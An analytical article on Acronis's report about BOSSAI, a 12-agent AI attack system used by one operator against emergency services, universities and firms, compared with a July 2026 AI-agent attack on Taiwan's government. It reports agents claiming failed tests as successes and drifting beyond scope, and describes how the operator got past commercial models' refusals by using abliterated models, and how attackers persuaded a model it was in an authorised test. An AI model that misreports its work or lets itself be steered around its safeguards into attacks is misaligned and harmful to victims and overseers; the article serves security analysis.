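# Acronis's discovery and analysis of the BOSSAI AI agent attack system

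## What Acronis published, and the background needed to read it

BOSSAI is a system of 12 AI agents that an attacker used against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including emergency services in Taiwan and universities in Thailand. The security company Acronis made it public on 4 November 2026 in a research report, *BOSSAI*, which attributed the whole operation to one person in Taiwan. Twelve days later, Taiwanese investigators announced three suspected hackers. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) reports that two of them were placed in preventive detention in a case about the alleged sale of ambulance data to funeral homes.

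### Acronis and its researchers

Acronis sells software to managed service providers, which look after the computers of other businesses. Its job advertisement on Built In, *Cybersecurity Researcher*, says the product combines data protection, security and remote management of machines. Acronis says its Threat Research Unit (TRU) studies malware, ransomware and phishing, handles incidents and runs workshops. According to the advertisement, the same unit also builds the detection rules that protect customers' systems.

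Acronis's commercial interest matters a little for reading the BOSSAI report. Later in November the company was promoting *TRU Cyber Pulse 2026*, its first general overview of the year's threats, which includes BOSSAI as one of its cases. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Acronis says AI is speeding up cyberattacks across cloud* that the company's security chief, Gerald Caron, used the occasion to recommend "an AI-native platform" that unifies protection and management, which is roughly what Acronis sells. This interest is a reason to be careful with the BOSSAI report's sweeping sentences, such as the one in its introduction about "the shape of things yet to come", but not to doubt a list of files or the record of a refused prompt.

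Three people signed the report alongside the unit. Eliad Kimhy, a senior researcher, previously led a security research team at the internet company Akamai and helped create *Malicious Life*, a podcast on the history of cybersecurity, according to InfoconDB's *Eliad Kimhy*. Santiago Pontiroli leads the unit's threat intelligence research. He specialises in state-backed and criminal groups and in malware analysis, according to SANS's *Santiago Pontiroli*. Subhajeet Singha, also a senior researcher, did similar work at the security labs of Quick Heal, an antivirus company, according to Seqrite's *Subhajeet Singha*.

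BOSSAI differs from the unit's usual material. The unit's reports, listed in Acronis (2026), cover ransomware gangs, password-stealing programs hidden in fake game cheats, and a spying campaign against supporters of the protests in Iran. Researchers normally begin with fragments, such as an uploaded malicious file, and infer the attacker from them. VirusTotal (2025), a service that stores and indexes suspicious files, described how the Acronis team pieced together one campaign against users in Colombia by searching for image files that contained legal vocabulary. With BOSSAI, the researchers had the attacker's own server, which was exposed on the internet.

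### The parts of the report

The report opens with a nine-point summary and an introduction, followed by a short part on a new term, "AI-augmented threat actor". The longest descriptive part comes next and covers the agents and their roles, the machines they ran on, and the victims. Two parts near the end cover the attacker's collection of tools and attribution, which is a judgement, made with a stated level of confidence, about who carried out an attack. The last part lists indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that defenders can look for in their own records.

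Acronis describes the attacker's purpose differently in the introduction and the summary. In the introduction, it refers to "persistent espionage campaigns". In the summary, it more cautiously calls the attacker's affiliation and goal unclear and presumes that the purpose was money.

### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, it only produces text. An AI agent is a language model with tools attached, such as a web browser, a program that searches files, or a command line that can run any other program. The tools let it carry out a task over many steps.

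A harness is the software that runs a model in a loop with its tools. It sends the model a text containing the task and a list of available tools. The model's output may include a request, in a fixed format, to run one of them. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the output marks the task as finished or a person steps in. Much of what people call an agent's autonomy is a setting in the harness, which can either pause for a person's approval before each use of a tool or run every requested tool immediately.

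Several agents can run on one model, and one agent can switch between models, so agents and models need separate counts. Acronis's count of 12 agents is therefore compatible with the "more than 10 AI models" that Pogorelec (2026) mentions in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, an article on *Cyber Pulse*.

An MCP (Model Context Protocol) server is a standard connector between a model and a tool. Despite the name, it is often just a small program on the same machine. It tells the model, in a uniform format, what the tool does, what input it needs and what it returns. Without a standard, programmers would have to write a new connection for every pairing of model and tool. *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the BOSSAI operator had many of these connectors, linked to ordinary security programs such as Nmap,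 which maps the machines and services on a network, and Ghidra, which helps analysts work out how a finished program works.

Acronis calls the 12 agents a mesh because they had separate and partly overlapping roles. The agents did not communicate with one another directly. According to Lagonsin, the operator moved text from one agent to the next by hand.

The case involves two kinds of model. A commercial model here means one that a company offers with its safety training in place, so it tends to refuse requests for help with a crime. This includes the Chinese open-source models that Acronis mentions, although anyone can download those and run them privately. An abliterated model is one whose trained tendency to refuse someone has removed. It runs on machines the user owns or rents, where no provider can monitor it or close the account.

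### Penetration testing and the weaknesses in the case

Penetration testing is the profession of attacking systems with their owners' permission to find weaknesses. An engagement letter sets out who has agreed to the test and which systems are in scope, and the tester afterwards writes a report so that the owner can make repairs. Nearly everything else about the job looks the same as a crime; a scan of a bank's network, for example, uses the same program and steps whoever orders it. The commercial models in the BOSSAI case therefore asked the operator for proof of authority, since nothing else could have distinguished a test from an attack.

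Programmers have been building open-source platforms that hand parts of this job to AI agents. Each platform packages a harness, a set of testing tools and written instructions for the stages of a test. Anyone can download one for free, and both security teams and attackers have uses for them. Google's security researchers warned on 30 October 2026, five days before the Acronis report, that attackers were using a platform called ARTEX and others like it for intrusions at machine speed (the full guidance is in Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026)). The BOSSAI operator relied on similar platforms. They produce a list of suspected weaknesses, and a false positive is a listed weakness that does not exist.

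An API, or application programming interface, is the part of a system that other programs use to request data. For example, a phone app that shows the next bus gets the times by sending a request to the bus company's API. No person looks at the request, so the API has to check who sent it and what data they may see. If that check is missing or weak, a program can collect thousands of records without opening a web page.

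SQL injection is a weakness in websites that keep their data in a database. Programs query these databases in a language called SQL, and some careless sites paste whatever a visitor types into a form straight into a query. A visitor can then type a fragment of SQL where the site expects a name, and the database will run a query that the site's owner never meant to allow. Programmers have known about the problem for decades and can prevent it by passing the visitor's text to the database separately from the command. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that several of the confirmed thefts in the BOSSAI case used SQL injection, at a lending firm in Taiwan and three universities in Thailand.

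People in Taiwan call 119 for a fire or an ambulance. Each call creates a case record with the time, response type, case status and location. The dispatch records in the BOSSAI case are these call records, not tracking data for ambulances on the road. Even so, a street and a time can be enough to work out whose emergency it was.

### Four degrees of harm

Accounts of BOSSAI are easy to misread because "attacked", "hit" and "breached" can each mean several things. It helps to use four narrower words instead. An organisation is targeted if the attacker has selected or scanned it. Data are exposed if anyone can reach them. A system is accessed once the attacker has entered it, and data are exfiltrated once the attacker has copied them out.

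A system is targeted when an attacker checks it for weaknesses, even if the attacker never gets in. It is exposed when it is open to outsiders, whether or not anyone attacks it. It is accessed when an attacker gets in. Data is exfiltrated when an attacker copies it and takes the copy away, even if the originals stay in place.

One of the four can apply even when the one below it does not. Number 30 was never exposed, and number 12 may never have had an intruder. They also require different evidence. A list of addresses in the attacker's files is enough to establish targeting, but establishing exfiltration requires something like the copied data.

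The agents targeted hundreds of organisations, but The Hacker News reported that they accessed systems or collected data at only about 10. The same article pointed out that Acronis's report is inconsistent about medical data. The report's summary lists medical data as exfiltrated, but its detailed account of a Taipei patient-record platform supports only the word "exposed".

### The "AI-augmented threat actor"

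In security, a "threat actor" is any person or group that attacks computer systems. Acronis calls one that uses AI an "AI-augmented threat actor", or AAT. In a statement that Lagonsin quoted, the unit said that AI gives one individual "significantly greater reach and operational capacity" but does not necessarily make an attacker more sophisticated. An AAT, then, carries out familiar attacks on many more targets at a time. Acronis does not seem to have beginners in mind. It credits the BOSSAI operator with a system that many professionals would like to have built, and Pontiroli, summing up the unit's year in a comment that Mitchell printed, spoke of AI helping "capable operators".

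Taken literally, the label is too broad to be of much use, because by autumn 2026 attackers of all sorts were using AI. As recently as March, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reported only early experiments with AI agents, a practice that Microsoft had "not yet observed at scale". In August, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). In late November, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) described campaigns in which attackers had used autonomous agents, mostly with standard tools, to break into several kinds of system.

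The most useful numbers come from Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which sorted a year of attacks that involved AI by the techniques used. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, the data covered 832 banned accounts, of which 67.3% had used AI to write malware and only 6.5% to help them move through a network they had already entered. Because these are counts of accounts at one company, they are better evidence of what attackers wanted from AI than of how many intrusions involved it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* also questioned the habit of judging how dangerous an attacker is by technical sophistication. Acronis makes a similar point about reach, which is the part of the AAT idea worth keeping.

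Acronis writes in its introduction that AI-assisted attacks "are becoming common", but it calls the 12-agent mesh new. The report is more notable for showing one attacker's entire working environment, including the failures, though that view depends on what was on the server.

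## The exposed server and what its files can prove

The Hacker News reported that Acronis's researchers first took the server for a misconfigured development system. Programmers use such machines to build and test software, and often secure them poorly. In fact, the operator was running the attacks from this server. It held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the operator's command history, hacking tools, credentials and data from victims.

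It is unclear how the researchers found the server. In the report's introduction, Acronis writes only that its team "identified and investigated" the campaign "in recent weeks". Neither Lagonsin nor Reyes (2026), in *Lone attacker's AI agents pulled Taipei dispatch records*, explains the discovery. This matters because if a hacked customer complained, Acronis would also have evidence from a victim, and if a rival criminal tipped it off, someone might have tampered with the files. It also matters whether the researchers logged in to the server or only downloaded publicly accessible files, because logging in can change things by accident and may require legal permission.

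### Two similar finds from October 2026

Another discovery from the same autumn is more fully documented in public. *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*, by the security company VULONE, says the investigation began with a tip from a security researcher on X. From 29 September to 15 October, a whole directory on an attacker's server had been accessible without a password. VULONE downloaded the 339 files in it and computed a hash of each, which is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The company then entered the server itself, which it says it did "under authorization", and collected 16.4 gigabytes of material.

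That material documented 66 operations against named organisations, 48 of which had gained some level of access. VULONE also found that more than 19,000 internet addresses had sent requests to the open directory, and that at least one other party was downloading the same database files. Outsiders other than Acronis may likewise have copied the victims' data from the BOSSAI server.

SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) concerns affiliates of two ransomware groups, who rent the groups' file-locking software and give them a share of the ransom. SOCRadar's researchers found seven exposed servers with AI chats, stolen credentials and 46 builds of that software, according to Ahmed's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (2026). The 8,257 messages came from 133 sessions, and the affiliates targeted an estimated 62 organisations, according to The Hacker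 News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). The attackers' own logs recorded mixed results against large companies' security software. Attackers do not advertise such results, which is why these logs and the BOSSAI files are valuable. The attacker SOCRadar described also supplied infrastructure to various partners in the ransomware trade, so several people may have used a single server.

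Such carelessness is fairly common. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* mentions an attacker whom Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, discovered through a misconfigured AI agent and described in July. An attack server from April held a similar mix of files to BOSSAI's. The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed AI assisted mass exploitation and credential harvesting* (2026) counts more than 13,000 files on it, including victims' data, material from credential theft, and traces of the AI tools the attacker used daily. The BOSSAI server had about seven times as many files, but the count is a poor measure of the evidence because a single open-source program can consist of thousands of files, and the operator used many such programs.

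### Evidence from the attacker's side

Researchers more often work with evidence from victims. For *Ungentlemanly behavior*, the security company Sophos studied 15 intrusions to learn how one set of ransomware affiliates works. Investigators can often tell from a victim's logs whether an intruder got in and what left the network, but those logs cover only one target and rarely reveal whether a person or an AI agent chose the next step.

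A model provider has different evidence. It can read the prompts and answers, and it knows which account they belong to. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking operation that relied on its AI and had attacked roughly 30 targets, a few of them successfully. It moved to shut the operation down and notify those affected, Taipei Times (2025) reported. But BOSSAI's attacking agents ran almost entirely on abliterated models that no provider could monitor, so the model companies have hardly any logs of their attacks. They may have records of the operator's coding work and the requests that their models refused.

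The attacker's own files fill that gap, because they preserve instructions, plans and failed attempts that leave little or no trace elsewhere. They are weaker evidence of who the attacker is, since a person can rent a server under a false name. VULONE's researchers concluded that the best way to identify their attacker was through the billing and identity records for the attacker's AI accounts. The BOSSAI operator also used commercial models, so similar records may exist for that operator.

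Taiwan's investigators now also have the computers and phones they seized on 12 and 13 November, according to *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體* (張, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. They reached the case by a different route, after a funeral operator's clash with a family in September brought it to light, according to *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊* (詹, 2026), a report for Taiwan's public broadcaster. A seized laptop could tie a particular person to the server, which the server's files alone probably cannot do.

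### What each class of file can establish

The agents' conversations are the best evidence of intent. They preserve the whole exchange between model and tools, so a researcher can read what the operator wanted, what the agent tried and in what order, and where a model refused. Success is harder to establish, because BOSSAI's agents sometimes reported failed tests as successes. A model's claim that it broke into a database is weak evidence by itself, and the raw tool output a few lines above it is more reliable. If that output contains a table of real account names, the query very likely worked.

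Command history is an ordered list of the commands typed on a machine. It normally leaves out the results, so it shows what someone attempted but not whether it worked. In July 2026, Group-IB, another security company, found an open server in Latvia with command histories covering more than 14 months of attacks. Many of the findings rest on these recorded commands, without independent proof of a break-in, according to IntelFusions' *Exposed server spills hacker's 14 months of attacks* (2026). The evidence is much stronger for one Romanian organisation because two files on the server match. The attacker's script created an administrator account with a particular name on every device it broke into, and a configuration file stolen from the organisation contained that name.

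A command history is also tied to an account on the machine rather than a person. If two people share a password, their commands appear in the same history, and a partner who only receives the stolen data by phone doesn't appear in it at all. Acronis therefore also needs other clues to support its judgement that BOSSAI had one operator.

Tools show little beyond what their owner is able to do. Security professionals everywhere have tools such as Nmap and Ghidra, so a script written for one named victim is much stronger evidence than either of them.

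Some credentials may be the operator's own, for rented servers or AI accounts, and those help with attribution. Others may be victims' passwords, which a criminal can steal, guess or buy. A researcher cannot find out whether a stolen password works without trying it, which would be an intrusion. Unless there is also a record of a successful login, a list of passwords shows only that the operator might have had access.

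Data from victims is the strongest evidence of exfiltration, provided that it came from a break-in. The operator had a directory of about 206,800 Mexican home telephone records, with names and addresses, but according to Reyes it came from government statistics, lists of postal codes and data from the telecoms authority. Anyone who found the file without the conversations around it could easily have mistaken it for stolen data.

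The files, which Acronis's researchers can check but their readers cannot, could also resolve the contradiction in Acronis's report about the medical data from Taipei. If copies of the ECG readings or ambulance videos were on the server, the operator exfiltrated them. If the server held only an agent's note about a page that needed no login, "exposed" is the right word.

### The 12-day window

Reyes and Radar Digital both say the researchers watched the operation for 12 days. Neither gives the dates, but Acronis's phrase "in recent weeks" suggests that most or all of those days fell in October. Taiwan's authorities say the attacks began in April. If so, the researchers watched for roughly six per cent of the time between the first attacks and the report's publication.

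Several of the published numbers cover only this window. Lagonsin writes that nine of the 12 agents were active "during the period examined", so the other three may have been active in the summer. According to Reyes, in at least eight of the 11 countries the operator had scanned or queued targets but not yet attacked them when the researchers looked. The operator may have attacked some of them later.

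Stored files can cover events from long before live observation began. IntelFusions reports that Group-IB retrieved only 35 of 457 files before the server in Latvia went offline, but those files still contained more than a year of history. Acronis's files may well go back to April too, but its introduction does not date the oldest, and neither do Lagonsin, Reyes or Radar Digital.

Even a complete copy of the server would not show everything the operator did. The operator also had a fleet of rented servers, local graphics processors and other rented computing power. The copy would lack any records from those machines that were not also saved on the main server, along with anything the operator deleted. An organisation that is not among the victims Acronis identified may therefore still have been targeted.

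### What Acronis published and what it kept

Acronis published an account of the operation, figures such as a diagram of the mesh, an inventory of tools and a list of indicators of compromise. Outsiders can check the indicators most easily. A university that finds one of the operator's addresses in its own logs has confirmed that the operator targeted it, and may be able to tell from the same logs whether the attack worked.

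Most of Acronis's other claims can be checked only with the raw files. Outsiders cannot verify the count of 90,000 files or read every refused request in context. They also cannot check the finding that more than half of the serious weaknesses reported by one testing tool were false positives, because they would need the full list of reported weaknesses and a record of how the researchers tested each one.

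Acronis has good reasons not to release everything, because the files contain victims' personal data and credentials that may still work, and since mid-November they have also been possible evidence in a criminal case. There are options short of full release, though. VULONE keeps its list of hashes with the case record, where a court could use it to confirm that nobody has altered the files since. Acronis could also let a second company examine a copy, which would add more to the report's credibility than any further detail from Acronis.

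Relying on one company's analysis of an attacker's files has been a problem in Taiwan before. Tenable discusses another campaign there, for which only Dream Security had published an analysis of the attacker's archive. Tenable's analysts thought the attacker was most likely a contractor close to the Chinese state or a patriotic hacker, but they could not rule out state sponsorship. No second company had corroborated a link to a specific state body.

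The number of press articles about BOSSAI does not corroborate Acronis's account. Reyes relied on The Hacker News, which relied on Acronis, and so sensibly gave the article's own analysis only moderate confidence. The Taiwanese investigation is a better check because the investigators have their own evidence. Their use of the name BOSSAI is weaker support, since Acronis had already published the name when they announced it.

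Readers also have to trust Acronis's selection of the material, and its commercial interest goes beyond the platform that Caron recommended. In June 2026 it launched GenAI Protection, a product that monitors how a company's staff use AI and blocks malicious prompts, according to 中央社's *Acronis發表AI安全新方案 強化企業治理* (2026), a company release. In a second release, 中央社's *Acronis推動AI原生策略 邁向MSP自主IT新時代* (2026), the company claims to protect more than 750,000 businesses and to be trusted by financial and government bodies in Taiwan. BOSSAI's operator concentrated on those sectors in Taiwan, along with the emergency services, so an alarming report helps Acronis sell its products there.

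Acronis's report is more credible because so much of it covers the agents' blunders, which make BOSSAI look less formidable. The summary is less restrained, since it puts the hundreds of targeted organisations ahead of the far fewer confirmed breaches. SOCRadar and VULONE also sell security products, so comparing Acronis's findings with theirs does not remove the concern about commercial bias.

### Whether anyone warned the victims

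The Hacker News noted that Acronis does not say in its report whether it told the affected organisations or Taiwan's authorities, or whether outsiders can still reach the exposed data. Reyes advises readers to treat both points as unknown. That seems right, because Acronis may have warned people privately, and police preparing a search would have had reason to ask for silence.

One hint comes from Taiwan, where the fire department of Taoyuan, a city near Taipei, said it had tightened the security of its system's connections after receiving intelligence, 張 reports. The department did not name the source, which could have been Acronis, the Investigation Bureau or someone else.

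Other companies have been explicit about notifying victims. CloudSEK found another ransomware affiliate's open server and watched one data theft while it was still running. It says it notified the affected organisations before publishing, according to IntelFusions' *Ransomware affiliate robbed victims and his own gang too* (2026).

The 12 days of observation make the question more pressing. Researchers learn more the longer they watch a live attack, but the victims may keep losing data while they wait. In Taipei, anyone who knew where to look, including people unconnected to BOSSAI, could have opened patient records without a login. A public report also warns the attacker, and whoever ran BOSSAI could read about it on 4 November, eight days before the searches began.

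## How the 12 agents were organised, and how autonomous they were

Acronis reconstructed the agents' division of labour from the files on the server. Some of the 12 agents built and maintained the infrastructure, and others looked for weaknesses and attacked. Lagonsin lists report-writing as a separate task. The roles sometimes overlapped, so two agents could do much the same work.

The number of agents is a poor measure of the system's power, because adding one can be as easy as copying a folder and rewriting the standing instructions in it. Three of the 12 were idle in the period that Acronis examined, and an idle agent is only files on a disk. How much the other nine could do at once depended on the machines that ran their models.

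The operator used virtual private servers, local graphics processors and rented computing power. A virtual private server is a rented share of a machine in a data centre, so a scan sent from one reaches the target from the data centre's address, not from the attacker's home. Graphics processors run the language models, but only models that fit in their memory, and Acronis describes the local models as short of resources. Agents that shared a few processors would probably also have had to wait for one another.

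Through the MCP servers, the agents could use the same programs as a human penetration tester. Besides Nmap and Ghidra, Lagonsin names programs that test websites' databases, guess passwords, try out known weaknesses and operate a web browser. The agents chose which program to run next and read the output, work that a human tester would otherwise do. Reading output takes up a good part of a human tester's day, because a scan of a large network can produce pages of terse text with only one useful line.

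### How a finding passed from one agent to another

If the operator wanted to get into a university's website, for example, a scanning agent would receive the address, run its tools in a loop, write a report listing the weaknesses it suspected, and stop. The operator would read the report, decide whether anything in it was worth pursuing, and paste the text into the conversation of an attacking agent. That agent would try the suspected weaknesses and write its own report for the operator. Lagonsin therefore places the operator "at the centre of the system", and The Hacker News also describes the pasting as manual.

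The attacking agent started with only the pasted report and had not seen the scan, so if the report presented a guess as a fact, the agent might spend hours working from a false premise. A careful operator could have reduced this problem by also pasting the raw tool output, though everyone would then have had more text to read.

One operator had to read all the reports, and Acronis found that the agents produced more than one person could handle. As a hypothetical example, if nine agents each produced one report an hour and each report took seven minutes to read, the operator would need 63 minutes to read an hour's reports, before deciding or pasting anything. Adding a tenth agent would mostly increase the backlog.

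Because a person relayed the scan reports to the attacking agents, that person had the chance to notice before an attack that a report made no sense, or that the organisation in it was an ambulance service. Whoever pasted a report about a named emergency service into an attacking agent can hardly disclaim responsibility by arguing that the agents acted on their own.

It is unclear why the operator never automated this step. Software that passes text between agents is freely available, and someone who could build the rest of BOSSAI could presumably have installed it. Perhaps the attacking agents ran on unreliable models, so the operator didn't trust them to act on each other's reports. The operator may also have grown used to working that way.

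### Whether BOSSAI was a mesh

Each of BOSSAI's 12 agents exchanged text only with the operator. Engineers would call this arrangement a star or hub-and-spoke network, as opposed to a mesh, in which members connect directly to many of the others.

A mesh of agents can keep working after losing a member because the others can route around it. BOSSAI, by contrast, relied on its operator to pass results between agents. An agent could finish its current task while the operator slept, but the next agent would not receive the result until morning.

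Acronis writes that the agents were "working together to achieve compromise". This fairly describes the outcome, since one agent's findings did become another's starting point, but it suggests coordination that the software did not have. Agents on the same server can in principle communicate indirectly by reading files that other agents have left there, and Lagonsin's statement that the agents did not communicate "directly" does not rule this out. Even so, "mesh" is better read as Acronis's name for the set of agents than as a technical description.

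### "Excessive autonomy"

Acronis criticises the agents' "excessive autonomy", which is an accurate description of how they worked within a task. An agent could make hundreds of choices without anyone's approval, such as which tool to run, which address to try next and when to give up. Across the campaign as a whole, the agents had very little autonomy, because none of them could start another agent on a new task and a person had to move their results by hand.

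The operator had also told the agents not to bother him or her with questions. This goes further than the harness setting that lets tools run without approval, because it discourages the model from asking anything, so an agent that was unsure what the operator wanted had to guess. The operator already had a lot to read, which would explain the instruction.

In one case, the operator probably lost a target because of an agent's guess. During a search related to Mexico, the agent found a computer belonging to the Honduran military, judged it to be out of scope and dropped it, Lagonsin reports. Acronis counts it among several potentially lucrative targets that the agents passed over. Acronis cannot be certain that the operator would have attacked the computer. But the operator was targeting military systems elsewhere, and Acronis found no clear goal beyond getting into as many organisations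 as possible, so there is no obvious reason why Honduras would have been off limits.

The agent may have treated the word "Mexico" in its task as a boundary, and so followed the operator's instructions more literally than the operator meant them. Or the idea of scope may have come from penetration testing. The operator's open-source platforms were made for such tests, and language models are trained on text that contains a lot of advice about staying within their scope. A human accomplice would probably have asked whether Honduras was of interest, but the agent had instructions not to ask.

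The relay made such omissions hard to catch. The operator could pass on only what appeared in an agent's report. To be sure of finding a target that an agent had dropped, the operator would have had to read the agent's full conversation, which they were trying to avoid.

None of this made BOSSAI safer for outsiders. Acronis also warns of scope drift, in which an agent goes beyond its assigned task. An agent that decides for itself when a task is finished can stop too early, as with the Honduran machine, or go on to attack an organisation that nobody chose. It is also unclear how much the operator lost in Honduras. Acronis refers to a military base, but Lagonsin refers to a host, meaning one computer on a network, and an internet-facing computer may only serve a public web page.

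It is less clear who chose the targets. The Hacker News says the agents selected 489 potential Thai targets across 45 institutions. Lagonsin says the operator used search tools to find hundreds of possible university targets, then put the most vulnerable-looking ones first. Both accounts can be right if the operator asked for Thai universities and the agents compiled and ranked the list, which would mean the agents chose many of the individual targets.

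### The July attack on Taiwan's government

In another attack in Taiwan, software did the passing on. On 12 August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream described a "near-autonomous attack" on a government, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. Dream had found an online archive of nearly 1,400 files from the attacker. Its post did not name the government. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the July attacks a day later, according to Al-Monitor's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026).

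According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646*, the attack lasted from 1 to 4 July and more than 2,564 personnel records were stolen. In those four days, the agents mapped 21 connected government systems and cracked 85 employees' accounts. The attackers had built their system from two popular open-source agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw.

SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports that the agents attacked in 12 waves of up to eight agents running in parallel, each with its own target or technique. The software fed the results of one wave into the next. It also searched public databases and security publications for methods that suited the systems it was attacking, in research sessions labelled "Learning Cycles" in its logs.

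The software decided what to try next by scoring each finding on the evidence for it. It then scored whole plans on how many of their steps it had already confirmed and how likely they were to meet an obstacle it could not get around. It gave its most successful plan, which used the cracked accounts to enter other systems, a 99% chance of success, and 84 of the 85 accounts worked. That is impressive, but it is only one forecast, and it is the best known because the plan succeeded. Judging whether the scores were reliable in general would require the forecasts for the plans that failed.

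The software also checked its own findings. It discarded seven false positives, including a supposed database weakness that turned out to be a mail server responding too slowly. According to its own logs, it accepted a finding only after six rounds of verification. It may have missed other false positives, and the cracked accounts and stolen records are stronger evidence than these logs that the design worked.

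### Hybrid, near-autonomous or fully autonomous

Taiwan's ministry described the July attack as "a hybrid approach in which hackers combined conventional operations with AI agents", according to Liu's CNN article, *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*. But the article opens by saying experts believe it was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. One of them, Kenny Huang, chairman of the Taiwan Network Information Center, considered it the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government.

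Others described the attack as less autonomous. Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, called it "near-autonomous rather than completely independent" in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*. He pointed out that people had still chosen the targets, set the objectives and put the software together, and had reportedly persuaded the model that it was taking part in an authorised test. Diana Kelley, Noma Security's security chief, told SecureWorld that people seemed to have picked the initial targets and then delegated much of the rest.

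Huang and Surace disagree less than they appear to. Huang seems to have been describing what happened after the agents started, while Surace began earlier, with the decision to attack Taiwan. An attack is fully autonomous by Huang's standard if nobody steers it once it is running. Surace's standard would require software to pick its own victims for its own reasons, so hardly any attack so far would meet it.

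The ministry's word "hybrid" casts more doubt on "fully autonomous", because it appears to refer to the hacking itself. If people carried out some of the intrusion by conventional means, the attack was not fully automated even after it began. But Dream and the ministry may have been describing slightly different things. Dream worked from the attacker's files, which would contain little trace of anything done by hand on another machine. The ministry could draw on its agencies' own records, and it sent its first alerts on 20 July, more than two weeks after the last wave in Dream's account, so its investigation may have covered later activity. "Near-autonomous" fits the four days that Dream documented, but nothing published about the attack supports "fully autonomous".

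The ministry's word "hybrid" would fit BOSSAI fairly well, as the system falls well short of even "near-autonomous". Its agents worked on their own within a task, but a person decided what happened after each task. The server also held the operator's own command history, which suggests the operator did some of the work by typing commands directly.

### Where the two cases differ

The July attack and BOSSAI used similar numbers of agents, with up to eight at a time in July and nine active ones in BOSSAI. The main difference was that the July software passed results between tasks, ranked the next steps and discarded some of its own mistakes, while BOSSAI's operator had to do all of this personally.

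Passing results by hand was also less of a disadvantage for BOSSAI's operator than it would have been for the July attackers, because the operator had less need for speed. The July targets were connected systems belonging to one government, where an account cracked in one system could give access to another, so each result was valuable to the next wave. BOSSAI's operator targeted hundreds of unrelated organisations. A weakness at a Thai university is no help in attacking a bank in Taipei, and a report on it could usually wait until the operator had time to read it.

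The July operation later spread to government IT suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. This looks like the reverse of the Honduran case, where agents dropped victims, but it is not certain that the agents chose the new ones. SecureWorld writes that the system moved on to these organisations. Dream's statement, quoted by CyberScoop, is "The attacker didn't stop at primary targets", which would also be true if a person had added them to a list.

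Both systems took skill to build. Dream said that a system at the July level needs careful adjustment to its task and "more work than 'just' running a model". Harry Thomas, technology chief of the security company Frenos, told SC Media that one operator could direct the equivalent of an entire team of attackers. BOSSAI let its operator make as many attempts as a team would, but a real team also has several people to read and question the results.

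Automating the handover would have removed that limit only if the agents' reports had been good enough to act on. The July software tested its findings before using them. Without a similar check, automation would have spread mistakes between BOSSAI's agents faster than the operator could by pasting their reports.

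## Refusals by commercial models, and the errors of the models used instead

Acronis attributes many of the agents' mistakes to the models they ran on, which it says the operator chose because commercial models refused some of the work. In conversations on the server, commercial models helped set up machines and write code but resisted prompts to find or exploit weaknesses. Several requested proof that the work was legal and stopped when they received none. The operator then gave most of the attacking to abliterated models, which are modified to suppress refusals. These produced many findings, but a lot of them were wrong.

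The refusals are well documented because the server held the prompts and answers. Acronis interprets the refusals as the cause of the errors, but the evidence for this is weaker.

### What counts as a refusal

In this section, a model refuses when it declines a task and does not do it. A model that prints a warning about the law and then writes the attack code has complied, and one that tries but produces broken code has failed rather than refused. Closing an account is an action by the provider and doesn't count as a refusal by the model. The agent that dropped the Honduran military computer didn't refuse either, since it was still working on the operator's task and had only drawn its limits too narrowly.

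Acronis found that multiple commercial models repeatedly requested proof of authorization and declined to help when the operator offered none. These refusals were conditional, since a genuine penetration tester could provide an engagement letter.

The published accounts differ slightly on how firmly the models refused. Acronis writes in its summary that every prompt of this kind met with "resistance", which could mean a warning or a question. According to The Hacker News, commercial models "mostly refused" and the attacking agents ran "almost entirely" on abliterated models, so a small part of the attacks may have used commercial models. The summary contains no count of refusals or list of the models, so readers can't calculate a refusal rate or compare one company's model with another's.

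Chinese open-source models also refused, and according to Acronis they "even lectured the operator on cyber laws". Their makers had evidently given them safety training that worked against plain requests. Such training protects less in these models than in one that runs only on a company's own servers, because anyone who downloads a model can alter their copy.

### Help that drew no refusal

Lagonsin reports that the operator used commercial models mainly for infrastructure and coding. A request to configure a rented server, or to repair a connector between a model and a scanning program, need not mention a victim and looks much the same whether it comes from a hospital's IT department or an attacker. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to programmers.

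This help still served the attacks, because the attacking agents needed servers and connectors to reach anyone. Acronis describes the commercial models as willing to "aid and abet" in various ways. Safety training kept commercial AI out of most of the attacking, but not out of BOSSAI altogether.

Other criminals have divided the work similarly. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes the Bissa scanner, whose operators used Anthropic's Claude to read and troubleshoot their code and to pick out the most valuable access they had gained. No one documented any attempt to get around Claude's safety training there. The digest also describes EvilTokens, a phishing service that used open models for its riskiest writing and an OpenAI model only to translate stolen emails.

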